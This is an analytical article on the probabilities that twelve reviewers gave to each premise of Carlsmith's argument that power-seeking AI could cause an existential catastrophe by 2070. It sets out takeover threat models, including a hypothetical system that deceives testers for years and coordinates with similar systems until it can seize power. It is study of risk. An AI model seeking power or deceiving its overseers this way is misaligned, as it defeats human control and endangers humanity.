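# Reviewers' Probabilities for the Six-Premise Argument on Power-Seeking AI

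## The six-premise argument, the reviewers and their numbers

Existential risk from power-seeking AI is the possibility that people build AI systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals, then permanently lose control of them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split the argument for this risk into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get roughly 5% for a catastrophe by 2070. Joe Carlsmith was then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, an American foundation that funds work on such risks. The foundation asked outside readers to review his report and give their own probability for each premise. Twelve agreed to publication, and their overall probabilities range from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

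Carlsmith uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but people could also survive and lose nearly everything their descendants might have achieved. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims come true. A later date would raise the probabilities without changing the reasoning.

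The report is narrower than its title might suggest. It leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, and those in which a faulty system does terrible damage without seeking power. It also puts less weight than some earlier writing on a sudden leap in AI capability or on one system coming to dominate the world.

### The systems in question

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, and persuasion, though it need not be good at everything. Agentic planning means that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness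 means that this model represents with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining or keeping power over humans and the environment.

Carlsmith's replies to two reviewers clarify this definition. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, found the line between planning and strategic awareness fuzzy. Carlsmith replied that planning means using a model to pursue objectives, while strategic awareness depends on how sophisticated the model is. Garfinkel, in his own copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions*, proposed a shorter definition of an APS system as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably gain it very significant and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith had two reservations. He had deliberately defined "advanced" relative to the world of 2021, because by the time such systems exist everyone may have stronger defenses, and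 a system that would be formidable in 2021 might then have little actual power. Garfinkel's wording would also count an oracle as an APS system, even though an oracle can write out plans but does not use them for any objective of its own.

The usual explanation for why such a system would seek power is instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals give an agent reason to seek power because power helps with nearly all of them. In the report, misaligned power-seeking means that a system gains or keeps power in ways its designers did not intend, because of a problem with its objectives. A system is practically PS-aligned (PS for power-seeking) if it does not do this on any input it actually receives.

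A system that would seize control of a bank's network if it had access can still count as practically PS-aligned if it never gets that access. Designers can therefore achieve practical PS-alignment by giving the system better objectives, limiting its abilities, or controlling the situations it faces. Carlsmith's argument uses this weaker standard rather than full PS-alignment, which he expects to be very difficult because it would also require the system to behave well on inputs it never receives.

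### The premises and the author's figures

Each premise after the first has a conditional probability, which assumes that all the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith marks this with a vertical bar, so "(2) | (1)" means the second claim given the first. Someone who doubts that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 must still assume that they will be when answering the second question. The six premises all have a deadline of 2070 and are listed below under the names Open Philanthropy used in its questionnaire.

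1. Timelines: it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. 65%.
2. Incentives, given (1): there are strong incentives to build them. 80%.
3. Alignment difficulty, given (1) and (2): it is much harder to develop APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned in use than to develop ones that would not be, but that still look attractive to deploy, at least superficially. 40%.
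4. High-impact failures, given (1) to (3): some deployed APS systems meet inputs on which they seek power in misaligned ways and do great harm, say more than $1 trillion of damage between them, in 2021 dollars. 65%.
5. Disempowerment, given (1) to (4): some of this power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until it has permanently disempowered more or less all of humanity. 40%.
6. Catastrophe, given (1) to (5): this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. 95%.

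The figure for Timelines is Carlsmith's own forecast, informed by other Open Philanthropy research and by expert opinion. He does not argue for it in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own. He also uses "incentives" in a broad sense. In his example, if people want tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though every buyer would prefer fireproof ones. The second premise can therefore hold even if nobody particularly wants strategically aware planners, provided that the useful systems turn out to be of that kind.

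The alignment difficulty premise says that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to deploy. It could be false because practical alignment proves manageable, or because testing exposes the unsafe systems and nobody wants to deploy them. Carlsmith was unsure about both possibilities, which is partly why he gave the premise a probability below 50%.

The trillion-dollar threshold in High-impact failures is about the damage done by six Hurricane Katrinas. He cites one estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. The premise therefore requires a very large disaster, but on a scale the world has already experienced.

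The disempowerment premise is the least precisely defined of the six. Garfinkel wrote that he could not tell which outcomes qualified, apart from obvious ones such as mass killing or rule by an AI government that ignores human wishes. Carlsmith answered that those were close to what he had in mind, and added the case in which nobody persecutes humans but they lose the resources and opportunities to pursue their own ends. Garfinkel also asked about a world dominated by digital emulations of human minds, as in Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Carlsmith was inclined to count literal emulations as humans. If they are not, he thought, much depends on how much power humans meant to hand over. He granted that a takeover through voluntary trade, which most people would have rejected on reflection, is a borderline case under his definition.

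The final premise is about unintended loss of control. Carlsmith allows that sharing power with AI systems may one day be right, as long as people choose it knowingly. He also admits he had not thought much about this premise.

### From six figures to one

The chance that all six premises hold is the product of the six numbers:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The cumulative probability falls from 65% to 52% after Incentives, 21% after Alignment difficulty, 13.5% after High-impact failures, 5.4% after Disempowerment and 5.1% after Catastrophe.

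Most of the other 95% in Carlsmith's estimate comes from cases where one of the first three premises fails, before anything has gone badly wrong. In 35% of all cases, APS systems are not feasible by 2070. In another 13% they are feasible but the incentives to build them are weak, and in 31% the incentives are strong but safe systems are not much harder to make than unsafe but tempting ones. In 7% no failure reaches the trillion-dollar mark, and in 8% such failures happen but people contain them. In the remaining quarter of one percent or so, humanity loses power but the result is not a catastrophe.

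He treated the 5% as a lower bound for power-seeking catastrophes, because one could occur without all six premises being true. Somebody might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. A system that falls short of the APS definition might also seek power. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases, an adjustment he called unprincipled.

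Carlsmith did not hold his estimate very firmly. In the public draft of the report, he describes assigning low-end and then high-end probabilities to the premises, which gave results of about 0.1% and about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind that day. He did not think the premises were precise enough for a prediction market. He also suspected that detailed pictures of the future like this one tend to be wrong, and he noted that his friends and colleagues were mostly people already worried about AI, which he expected to bias him in ways he could not easily correct.

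As a check, Carlsmith ran the argument again with three premises. He kept 65% for Timelines, gave 35% to a version of Alignment difficulty that does not assume strong incentives, and put 20% on deployed misaligned systems disempowering humans on the scale of an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, which he rounded to 5%. He lowered the second figure from 40% to 35% because, without strong incentives, a flawed system is less likely to look attractive to deploy. He did not think the exercise removed much bias, because he was already used to thinking in six steps. Several reviewers later objected to the six-step structure itself.

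In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report raising his overall estimate from 5% to above 10%. He did not update the probabilities for the six premises, so readers cannot tell from the report which ones had changed. The reviewers' figures usually appear next to the original 5%.

### The questionnaire

Each reviewer received the report and a form with twenty questions. According to the instructions at the start of Aschenbrenner's copy, dated 10 August 2021, short answers were fine and the probabilities needed only to convey a loose sense of where the reviewer stood, since even rough numbers were better than words like "plausible" or "significant risk". A footnote explains the probabilities in terms of bets. A reviewer who thinks an event is less than 10% likely would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die shows a 1 than win $10,000 if the event happens.

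The form then follows the report part by part. For each premise, reviewers read a summary of Carlsmith's reasoning, say whether they find it persuasive, and then give a rough probability for the premise, whose conditions are written out. Near the end, the form reprints Carlsmith's figures for all six premises, his total of about 5%, and his range of 0.1% to 40%. Reviewers then give their own overall probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 from scenarios in which all six premises are true. The last two questions ask for permission to publish the answers and the reviewer's name.

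The reviewers had just studied a long argument in which Carlsmith gave a probability for each step, and they saw his numbers again before giving a total. Some adopted them outright. Aschenbrenner wrote that 80% for Incentives seemed right to him and accepted Carlsmith's figures for the next two premises, but he warned that nearly all of his 40% on Alignment difficulty was for subtle misalignment rather than elaborate deception. Three other reviewers also gave 80% for Incentives. The answers are judgments on Carlsmith's argument, and they are probably closer to his figures than independent forecasts would have been.

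The overall probability also excludes AI catastrophes that don't satisfy all six premises. Eli Lifland put it at 30%, but said he would predict 35% to 40% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way.

Carlsmith wrote replies in many of the reviews, and Open Philanthropy published his replies alongside the comments. Some are longer than the passages they answer. He mostly defends the report but concedes some points. For example, Garfinkel suggested that the danger in a large automated organization might come from how people connect many AI models rather than from how any one model is trained. Carlsmith called this point important, particularly for a field in which people usually imagine one training procedure and one system.

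### The twelve reviewers

The panel leaned toward philosophers and people who already worked on the long-term future. Ben Levinstein taught philosophy at the University of Illinois, and David Wallace was a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh. Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad were philosophers at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research center that studied how to do the most good. Ben Garfinkel, also in Oxford, researched AI governance and had spent years examining arguments about AI risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner had graduated from Columbia University that spring, worked on the economics of growth, and described himself as less familiar with the AI debate.

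Other reviewers were closer to the technical side. Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which has long argued that AI is likely to end in disaster. Daniel Kokotajlo studied AI timelines at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Neel Nanda was a mathematics graduate starting a career in AI safety. Lifland belonged to Samotsvety, a group of competitive forecasters. Two reviewers, a software engineer on an AI research team (Anonymous 1) and an academic computer scientist (Anonymous 2), withheld their names.

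Carlsmith posted ten of the reviews online on 16 December 2021 as *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He added Lifland's in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format, so at least one set of answers is missing. In October 2023 Carlsmith added the forecasts of 21 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, who had answered almost the same questions.

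In the discussion under the reviews, Carlsmith explained how the twelve reviewers were chosen. Open Philanthropy approached some because it expected them to have well-developed disagreements with the report, in one direction or the other, and wanted the best objections. It picked others to see how thoughtful readers from different backgrounds would react. A few more came through a note to the Global Priorities Institute, and the rest by miscellaneous routes. When a commenter was surprised to find no mainstream machine-learning researchers on the list, Carlsmith replied that he would like to see more reviews from them, but that their reactions in particular had not been the priority. Two of the reviewers, Soares and Garfinkel, were already familiar with the report, which thanks them in its acknowledgments for input at earlier stages.

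Choosing people for strong disagreement helps collect objections but doesn't measure opinion well. It can widen the range at both ends, and any average will depend partly on who was invited.

### The table

The figures below come from the public spreadsheet that accompanies the reviews and are sorted by the final column, highest first. An empty cell means the reviewer gave no separate figure for that premise, and "N/A" is copied from the spreadsheet.

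| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | | 95%, given Timelines only | 95%, one figure for the last three premises | | | >77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
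| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith, for reference* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | N/A | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
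| Anonymous 2 | >99% (or >0.99%; ambiguous) | 50% | N/A | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% (premise possibly misread) | <0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Soares has no figures for some premises because he answered the three-premise version from the report's appendix. He gave about 85%, 95% and 95%, compared with Carlsmith's 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares's figures multiply to 77%, and he thought even that was somewhat low, so his overall figure has a "more than" sign. He also used his own idea of a dangerous AI system rather than trying to follow the APS definition. His second and third figures are not directly comparable with the other reviewers' answers because he was answering different questions.

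The entries for Anonymous 2 need more caution. The review does not make clear whether the Timelines figure is above 99% or above 0.99%. The very low figure for Catastrophe may come from a misreading, since everyone else who answered that premise in the six-step form gave it at least 50%. Even Thorstad, whose total was the lowest of all, gave it 98%. The direction of Anonymous 2's overall estimate is still clear.

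For most reviewers, the figure in the spreadsheet's last column follows from their premises, within rounding, although the column is labelled as not necessarily doing so. Garfinkel wrote only that his answers implied 0.4%. He later commented under the published reviews that he was surprised the number was so small and would have guessed closer to a couple of percent. His figure, at least, is therefore the product of his answers and not a separate judgment. Kokotajlo is the clear exception, since his six figures multiply to about 44% and he gave 65%.

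Seven of the twelve reviewers gave probabilities below Carlsmith's 5%, and five gave higher ones. The median is about 2.75%, halfway between Tarsney's 3.5% and the 2% that Wallace and Anonymous 1 both gave. Carlsmith later revised his figure to more than 10%, and at most four reviewers were above that, since Nanda gave 9%. The median is sensitive to who took part. Lifland and Levinstein, who were added later, both gave more than 5%, and the median of the ten reviews published in December 2021 was 2%.

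## How much each premise adds to the disagreement

Lifland's overall probability of 30% is about 74 times Garfinkel's 0.4%. Each total is the product of a reviewer's six answers, so if we divide Lifland's answer on each premise by Garfinkel's, the six unrounded ratios multiply to 74.

| Premise | Lifland | Garfinkel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 30% | 2.2 |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.1 |
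| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 15% | 5.0 |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Disempowerment | 80% | 30% | 2.7 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 1.3 |

Alignment difficulty accounts for more of this gap than any other premise. If Garfinkel had given Lifland's 75% for that premise and kept his other answers, his overall probability would have been 2%, and Lifland's would have been 15 times as high instead of 74 times. The remaining gap comes from the other five premises, where Lifland's probabilities were all moderately higher.

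The same division can be used to compare a reviewer with Carlsmith. Garfinkel's total is about a thirteenth of Carlsmith's, and Garfinkel wrote that the third premise, Alignment difficulty, seemed to be the most important point of disagreement. It has the largest ratio, 2.7, followed by Timelines at 2.2, and no other premise exceeds 1.3. Aschenbrenner named correction (whether people could rein in a misbehaving system) and catastrophe as his two main disagreements. His largest ratio is on Timelines, where he gave 25% against Carlsmith's 65%, a factor of 2.6. But Disempowerment, the premise about correction, adds a factor of 2 and Catastrophe a factor of 1.9, so together they lower his total more than Timelines does. He calculated that with Carlsmith's timelines his total would be about 1.3% instead of 0.5%.

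Two reviewers can also reach similar overall probabilities with different answers on individual premises. Tarsney's answers multiply to 3.5% and Anonymous 1's to 2.3%, yet Tarsney's 40% on High-impact failures is four times Anonymous 1's 10%. Anonymous 1's higher answers on Timelines, Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment offset much of that difference. A measure for the whole panel has to account for such offsets.

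### From one pair to nine reviewers

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the logarithm of a reviewer's total is the sum of the logarithms of the six answers:

log(total) = log(Timelines) + log(Incentives) + … + log(Catastrophe)

The variance of the left-hand side measures how widely the reviewers' totals spread. It splits exactly into six parts, one for each premise:

share of a premise = Cov(log premise, log total) ÷ Var(log total)

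The covariance is large when the reviewers who give a premise a low probability also have low totals. It is small when all the reviewers give similar probabilities, or when their differences on that premise have little relation to their totals. The six shares add up to 100%, whatever base the logarithms use.

Eight reviewers besides Thorstad answered all six questions: Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel, Kokotajlo, Levinstein, Lifland, Nanda, Tarsney and Anonymous 1. Soares can be counted as a ninth. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he gave offhand figures for the six-step version of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. Each reviewer's total here is the product of the six answers, so Kokotajlo's is 44%, not the 65% he stated.

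In natural logarithms, Garfinkel's 15% on Alignment difficulty, for example, is 1.32 below the average of the nine answers to that question, and his total is 2.74 below the average total. Multiplying these two distances gives 3.62. The products for all nine reviewers add up to 6.48, and the squared distances of the nine totals from their average add up to 27.52. Dividing 6.48 by 27.52 gives Alignment difficulty's share of the disagreement, 24%.

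The first column of figures below shows the shares for all six premises, and the other columns show the shares with one person added or removed. The shares are arithmetic on the public answers, and no reviewer calculated them.

| Premise | Nine reviewers | Thorstad added | Garfinkel removed | Wallace added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 19% | 1% | 17% | 25% |
| Incentives | 4% | 9% | 7% | 4% |
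| Alignment difficulty | 24% | 46% | 13% | 25% |
| High-impact failures | 18% | 7% | 25% | 15% |
| Disempowerment | 24% | 36% | 25% | 22% |
| Catastrophe | 10% | 0.5% | 13% | 9% |

Disempowerment and Alignment difficulty tie for the largest share of the disagreement among the nine reviewers, with Timelines and High-impact failures not far behind. No single premise explains why the totals differ so much. Incentives explains very little, and its share remains the smallest whichever reviewer is left out.

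The order of the other premises is much less secure. Without Garfinkel, Alignment difficulty's share falls from 24% to 13%. Without Anonymous 1, who gave the only answer below 40% on High-impact failures, that premise's share falls from 18% to 12%. Wallace left Catastrophe blank, so the main calculation excludes him and his 10% on Timelines, the lowest clear answer to that question. If he is included with 100% for Catastrophe, Timelines' share rises to 25%, equal to Alignment difficulty's. Soares's figures are the least considered of the nine, but excluding him changes no share by more than about three percentage points.

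The boundaries between premises are also uncertain. Garfinkel found High-impact failures and Disempowerment hard to judge separately. He wrote that a trillion dollars of damage could mean a financial crash, a pandemic or a bad economic policy, and that some of these would be much more alarming signs of what might follow than others. He would have preferred to skip High-impact failures and estimate permanent disempowerment directly. Aschenbrenner counted mostly catastrophic cases in his 20% for Disempowerment, and said he would have lowered his answer on Catastrophe if he had also counted milder ones.

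The premises' shares of the spread can be added together. High-impact failures and Disempowerment account for 43% of the spread among the nine reviewers, and adding Catastrophe brings the total to 53%, so about half of the disagreement is over what happens once flawed systems are in use. The rest is split almost evenly between Alignment difficulty and the first two premises combined, which are that people will be able to build APS systems and that they will have reason to.

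A premise's share measures how much it adds to the disagreement, not how much it lowers the estimated risk. If every reviewer had given a premise 5%, it would cut every total to a twentieth, but its share would be zero.

### High and low answers go together

The six shares don't show that reviewers who give a high answer on one premise tend to give high answers on the others. This tendency accounts for nearly 60% of the variance in the totals. If answers to different questions were unrelated, the variance of the totals would equal the sum of the variances of the six premises, but that sum is only about 40% of the actual variance. Kokotajlo and Soares are at or above 75% on every premise, while Garfinkel is at or below 50% on four of the six.

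This may mean that one underlying belief, such as a view of how competently people would respond to danger, drives several answers, or it may be a matter of temperament. Nine people are too few to tell which.

For *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the grantmaking body Future Fund, the health economist Alex Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk using a version of Carlsmith's premises. The survey dropped the 2070 deadline, assumed that someone invents AGI (an AI with general human-level abilities), and added a question about deliberate misuse. Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts, drawing the answer to each question at random from everyone who had answered it. One forecast might combine a pessimist's figure for alignment with an optimist's figure for disempowerment. This breaks up the consistent pessimism and optimism that produce much of the panel's spread.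 Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle" when answers to different questions are correlated.

Bates also compared the artificial forecasts below 3% with those above 35%. The answers on incentives hardly differed between the two groups, while the answers on disempowerment and deliberate misuse differed much more. The 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert averaged 76% on disempowerment, compared with 57% for all 42 respondents. On the other individual steps, the two averages were at most about 7 points apart. Bates's respondents were a different group answering different questions, so their agreement with the panel on Incentives and Disempowerment gives the pattern some support, but it cannot confirm the exact percentages.

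### What one very low answer does

Adding Thorstad to the nine reviewers raises Alignment difficulty's share of the variance from 24% to 46% and Disempowerment's from 24% to 36%, while Timelines' share falls from 19% to 1%. The variance becomes more than five times as large, and Thorstad accounts for about three quarters of the sum of squared distances from the new average.

This is because logarithms measure ratios. Going from 10% to 1% counts as much as going from 100% to 10%, although the first is a change of 9 percentage points and the second 90. Garfinkel's 15% on Alignment difficulty is about 15 percentage points above Thorstad's 0.1%, but 150 times as large. Soares's 90% is 75 points above Garfinkel's, but only six times as large. On a logarithmic scale, Thorstad is therefore nearly three times as far from Garfinkel as Soares is.

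Ratios are the right measure for explaining why one product is so much smaller than another. Bates uses a small example to show that later answers in a chain of multiplied probabilities cannot make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% would not raise that product.

People find it hard to tell very small probabilities apart. If Thorstad had written 1% for Alignment difficulty instead of 0.1%, he would still have been rating the premise as almost certainly false, and few people could explain why they hold one of those answers and not the other. Yet the change would reverse the order of the top two premises, with Disempowerment at 41% and Alignment difficulty at 36%. Thorstad's answers show clearly which two premises he rejects most strongly, but they are a poor guide to where the rest of the panel disagrees, so the other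 nine reviewers are a better starting point.

Anonymous 2 put Disempowerment "far below" 1%, so including this reviewer would have a similar effect. The calculation cannot include Anonymous 2, however, because that answer has no definite logarithm and the reviewer gave no figure for Alignment difficulty.

### The mean and the median

The mean of the reviewers' overall estimates, by contrast, depends mostly on the highest ones. The mean of the twelve stated estimates is about 17%, taking Soares's "more than 77%" as 77% and Anonymous 2's "less than 0.001%" as 0.001%. The median is 2.75%. Soares and Kokotajlo supply 71% of the sum behind the mean, and without them the mean would be 6%. Raising Thorstad's estimate to 1%, about 50,000 times his actual figure, would increase the mean by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

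The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates and converts the result back, is about 1% for the same twelve people. The very low estimates pull it down strongly, and leaving out Thorstad and Anonymous 2 would raise it to nearly 6%.

Bates found a similar gap. Multiplying the average answer to each survey question gave a risk of 18.7%, but the geometric mean of the artificial forecasts was 1.6%. About half of these forecasts were below 3%, and around 5% were at or above 50%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that the mean is misleading. Bates illustrates this with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and makes ten billion alien civilizations on heads and none on tails. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance of finding none.

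The example shows that an average can badly describe what anyone will observe, but it gives less reason to reject the mean when the quantities averaged are probabilities. Suppose a coin flip determines whether the risk of catastrophe is 30% or zero. Before seeing the result, a person buying insurance should treat the risk as 15%, which is the mean. The geometric mean is zero, so a buyer who used it would go without insurance against a real danger.

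If a reader thinks exactly one of the twelve reviewers is right but has no idea which, the reader's estimate of the risk would be the average of their probabilities, about 17%. Weighting the reviewers equally is a strong assumption, because adding one more reviewer like Soares or Thorstad would change the average. The median is a better guide to what a typical reviewer believed.

### Signs of anchoring

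Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate near a number one has already seen. The clearest sign of it is in Aschenbrenner's answers. He accepted three of Carlsmith's figures, and for the last two premises he wrote his own numbers next to Carlsmith's, as in "50%? (vs. Joe's 95%)". When asked for his overall probability, he listed the three places where he had departed from the report and calculated the result, so his total is an adjustment of Carlsmith's estimate.

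The evidence is weaker for the other reviewers. Four of the twelve (Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel, Tarsney and Wallace) gave Carlsmith's 80% on Incentives. Of the about 65 answers in the whole table, nine match Carlsmith's exactly, including Lifland's and Nanda's 65% on Timelines and Lifland's 95% on Catastrophe. But people tend to answer in round numbers, as the three reviewers who gave 50% on Incentives did, so some answers would match even if nobody had seen the report. Garfinkel may well have reached 80% himself. He gives the number without comment, after several paragraphs in which he agrees with the premise but accepts only some of the reasons for it.

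Even a little anchoring could noticeably change the premises' shares of the disagreement, especially the share of Incentives. Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel, who have the two lowest totals among the nine, both gave Incentives 80%. If both had given it 50%, as three other reviewers did, its share would have been about 12% instead of 4%.

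## Timelines and incentives: whether such systems will be built

The reviewers disagreed much more about whether people will be able to build APS systems by 2070 than about whether people will have strong incentives to. On Timelines, the answers range from Wallace's 10% to Soares's 85%, with Aschenbrenner at 25% and Garfinkel at 30%. Anonymous 2's entry is ambiguous but may mean above 99%, which would be the highest. On Incentives, seven of the twelve gave 80% or more.

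A reviewer's probability for Timelines is a poor predictor of their overall probability. Thorstad, whose overall probability is the lowest of all, gave Timelines 75%, ten percentage points more than Carlsmith. Anonymous 1 gave it 90%, but their overall probability was only 2%.

Carlsmith based his 65% mostly on other people's work, and Nanda wanted more discussion of it. Several reviewers were just as brief, and Garfinkel wrote only "30%". Wallace suspected that learning to build APS systems is closely connected with learning how AI goals and motivations work. If he is right, the knowledge that makes such systems possible will also help people make them safe. Aschenbrenner, Soares and Kokotajlo gave the fullest arguments about dates.

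### Aschenbrenner's late planners

Aschenbrenner expected human-level language models and many very capable narrow systems to come first, and strategic planners quite a bit later. He thought long-range planning was much harder than anything a language model does, so he gave APS systems a substantially lower probability than powerful AI in general.

He had in mind planning sophisticated enough to deceive people for years. A system would have to look harmless through extensive testing and then wide use in the real world, and coordinate with similar systems until together they held enough power to stop pretending. Carlsmith agreed that the planning would have to be sophisticated and that a human-level language model might not be capable of it. But he said he was already forecasting something more advanced, had more than deception in mind, and did not think coordination was necessary. Some of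 the gap between 25% and 65% therefore comes from disagreement about how much planning the definition requires.

The order of arrival also affected Aschenbrenner's later answers. If strategic planners come last, people will already have years of experience with other AI and can use it to help align the planners or defend against them. He called his longer timelines an important part of his optimism about alignment.

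### The case for short timelines

Soares gave six reasons for putting the probability of general AI within about fifty years above 80%. He thought AI had plausibly come further since 1970 than it still had to go. He recalled that, fifteen years earlier, people had called general AI distant because machines could not recognize images, play Go or write simple programs. By 2021 machines could do nearly all of this, and he found that skeptics struggled to name a comparable task.

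Carlsmith was sympathetic but much less sure. He replied that neuroscience has also made more than fifty years of good progress, yet may still be less than halfway to emulating a human brain because the brain is so hard to understand. He also pointed to the huge number of work tasks that people could do and AI could not. Soares thought good versions of the remaining abilities, such as programming and proving theorems, were "a hair's breadth away" from full general AI, so he expected AI to master the rest quickly. Carlsmith thought this assumed that AI would take over most mental work all at once. He contrasted it with a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, in which AI masters short tasks substantially before long ones.

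Soares's third reason came from the history of invention. He argued that experts can point to specific technical hurdles when a technology is very far off, and that AI had left that stage a few years earlier. Carlsmith answered that people have to understand a technology fairly well before they can identify the hurdles. Engineers know enough about fast interstellar spacecraft to list the problems with fuel and materials, but Carlsmith did not trust AI researchers to recognize a hurdle even if there was one.

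The other three reasons caused less argument. Soares knew of no project on the brink of general AI, but he would not have been very shocked to hear of one. Carlsmith felt much the same about general AI arriving in five years, though he thought two was "pushing it". Soares also considered Cotra's forecast conservative, because it starts from the computing power that training might need and he expected new ideas to reduce that need. Carlsmith noted that the forecast already allows for better algorithms. Finally, Soares had tried to adjust his expectations until AI progress was faster than he expected about as often as it was slower, which left him expecting a lot more progress. He offered to bet, and Carlsmith was open to it but wanted to work out his own view of timelines first.

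Kokotajlo's 77% was eight points below Soares's 85%, but he put most of that probability on early dates, with a median of 2030. He and Carlsmith discussed this in the comments under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Kokotajlo thought that someone who gives an 80% chance that the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more computing power would be enough to build such systems should give at least 40% to a millionfold increase. Otherwise, they would be claiming to know that a million times is too little and a trillion times is enough, when both are far outside anyone's experience. He also argued that the same reasoning would not have misled people before 2010, because computing power for AI training was then growing by a factor of perhaps ten or a hundred per decade. In 2021 he expected it to grow by a factor of 100,000 or a million.

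Carlsmith accepted the step from 80% to 40%, but his own figures were 65% for a trillionfold increase and 25% for a millionfold increase. That gave him about 20% for APS systems by 2030, compared with Kokotajlo's 50%. Both expected larger language models to keep improving along existing trends, at least for a while. They disagreed about whether the result would be an APS system or just a very good predictor of text. Carlsmith cited results for DeepMind's language model Gopher, which suggested that size alone helped little with mathematics and logical reasoning. Later models are much better at both.

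### What counts as an APS system

These forecasts are hard to compare because the reviewers did not all have the same kind of system in mind. Thorstad wanted more clarity about agentic planning and about how much of the world a strategically aware system has to understand. Lifland also wanted a clearer account of strategic awareness. Anonymous 2 was hesitant about the whole definition and wanted more discussion of the technology that would surround such systems. The Alignment Newsletter, summarizing Carlsmith's argument, noted that his notion of agentic planning is very broad and would include human thinking.

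Soares had in mind, roughly, systems that can reason long and deeply enough to invent something like lethal nanotechnology. He put little weight on strategic awareness and considered planning a much weaker condition than Carlsmith did. For example, a model might be trained to predict where every atom in an enzyme will be, but an engineer needs to know whether the enzyme will react with a particular catalyst, and most of the atoms don't matter for that. For Soares, a system that focuses on that question in order to design something that works is already planning, even if people build the design. His 85% and Aschenbrenner's 25% are therefore partly forecasts of different things.

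One of Garfinkel's three concerns about the definition was that large organizations do most of the tasks Carlsmith lists under advanced capability. Developing the International Space Station, for example, took thousands of people with different skills and many separate pieces of software. If AI automates work like that, the result may be a loose network of models rather than a single system. Comparing it to institutions might then be more useful than comparing it to human psychology, and keeping people at certain points in the network might prevent a lot of trouble. Garfinkel suggested a definition that excludes such networks. Carlsmith did not want readers to conclude that modular systems would have none of the problems he described. He thought modularity matters only if it makes a system easier to understand or control.

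Garfinkel's suggestion of a narrower definition would also lower the probability of the Timelines premise, even if AI did just as much of the world's work. A fully automated company could exist in 2060 without any single model in it that counts as an APS system.

Garfinkel's second concern was about planning. In the comments, he illustrated it with two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. One tries out sequences of moves internally before choosing, while the other relies on what its network has already learned. Only the first can find a better move by spending longer on it, and Garfinkel considered this ability to improve without further learning an important mark of a planner. Under Carlsmith's looser definition, a system plans if it runs something like a simulation and chooses its action partly because of the result, even if it would do no better when it faced the same problem again.

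Carlsmith accepted that Garfinkel's kind of planner is more dangerous because it can change its own behavior without new data. But his argument needs only a looser kind of planner, since a system that models the results of its actions can notice that power would help it.

Garfinkel's third concern was the word "objectives", which he thought led readers to imagine a system that single-mindedly pursues its goals to the extreme. His counterexample was a couch potato who plays video games at home, runs a few errands, and considers going to the gym but stays in. This person makes plans and understands what power is, but doesn't seem to need a delicate balance of goals to avoid seeking it. Garfinkel wrote that thinking of a relaxed AI system in terms of objectives makes building one sound like strapping thousands of powerful rockets to something and placing them so precisely that it hardly moves.

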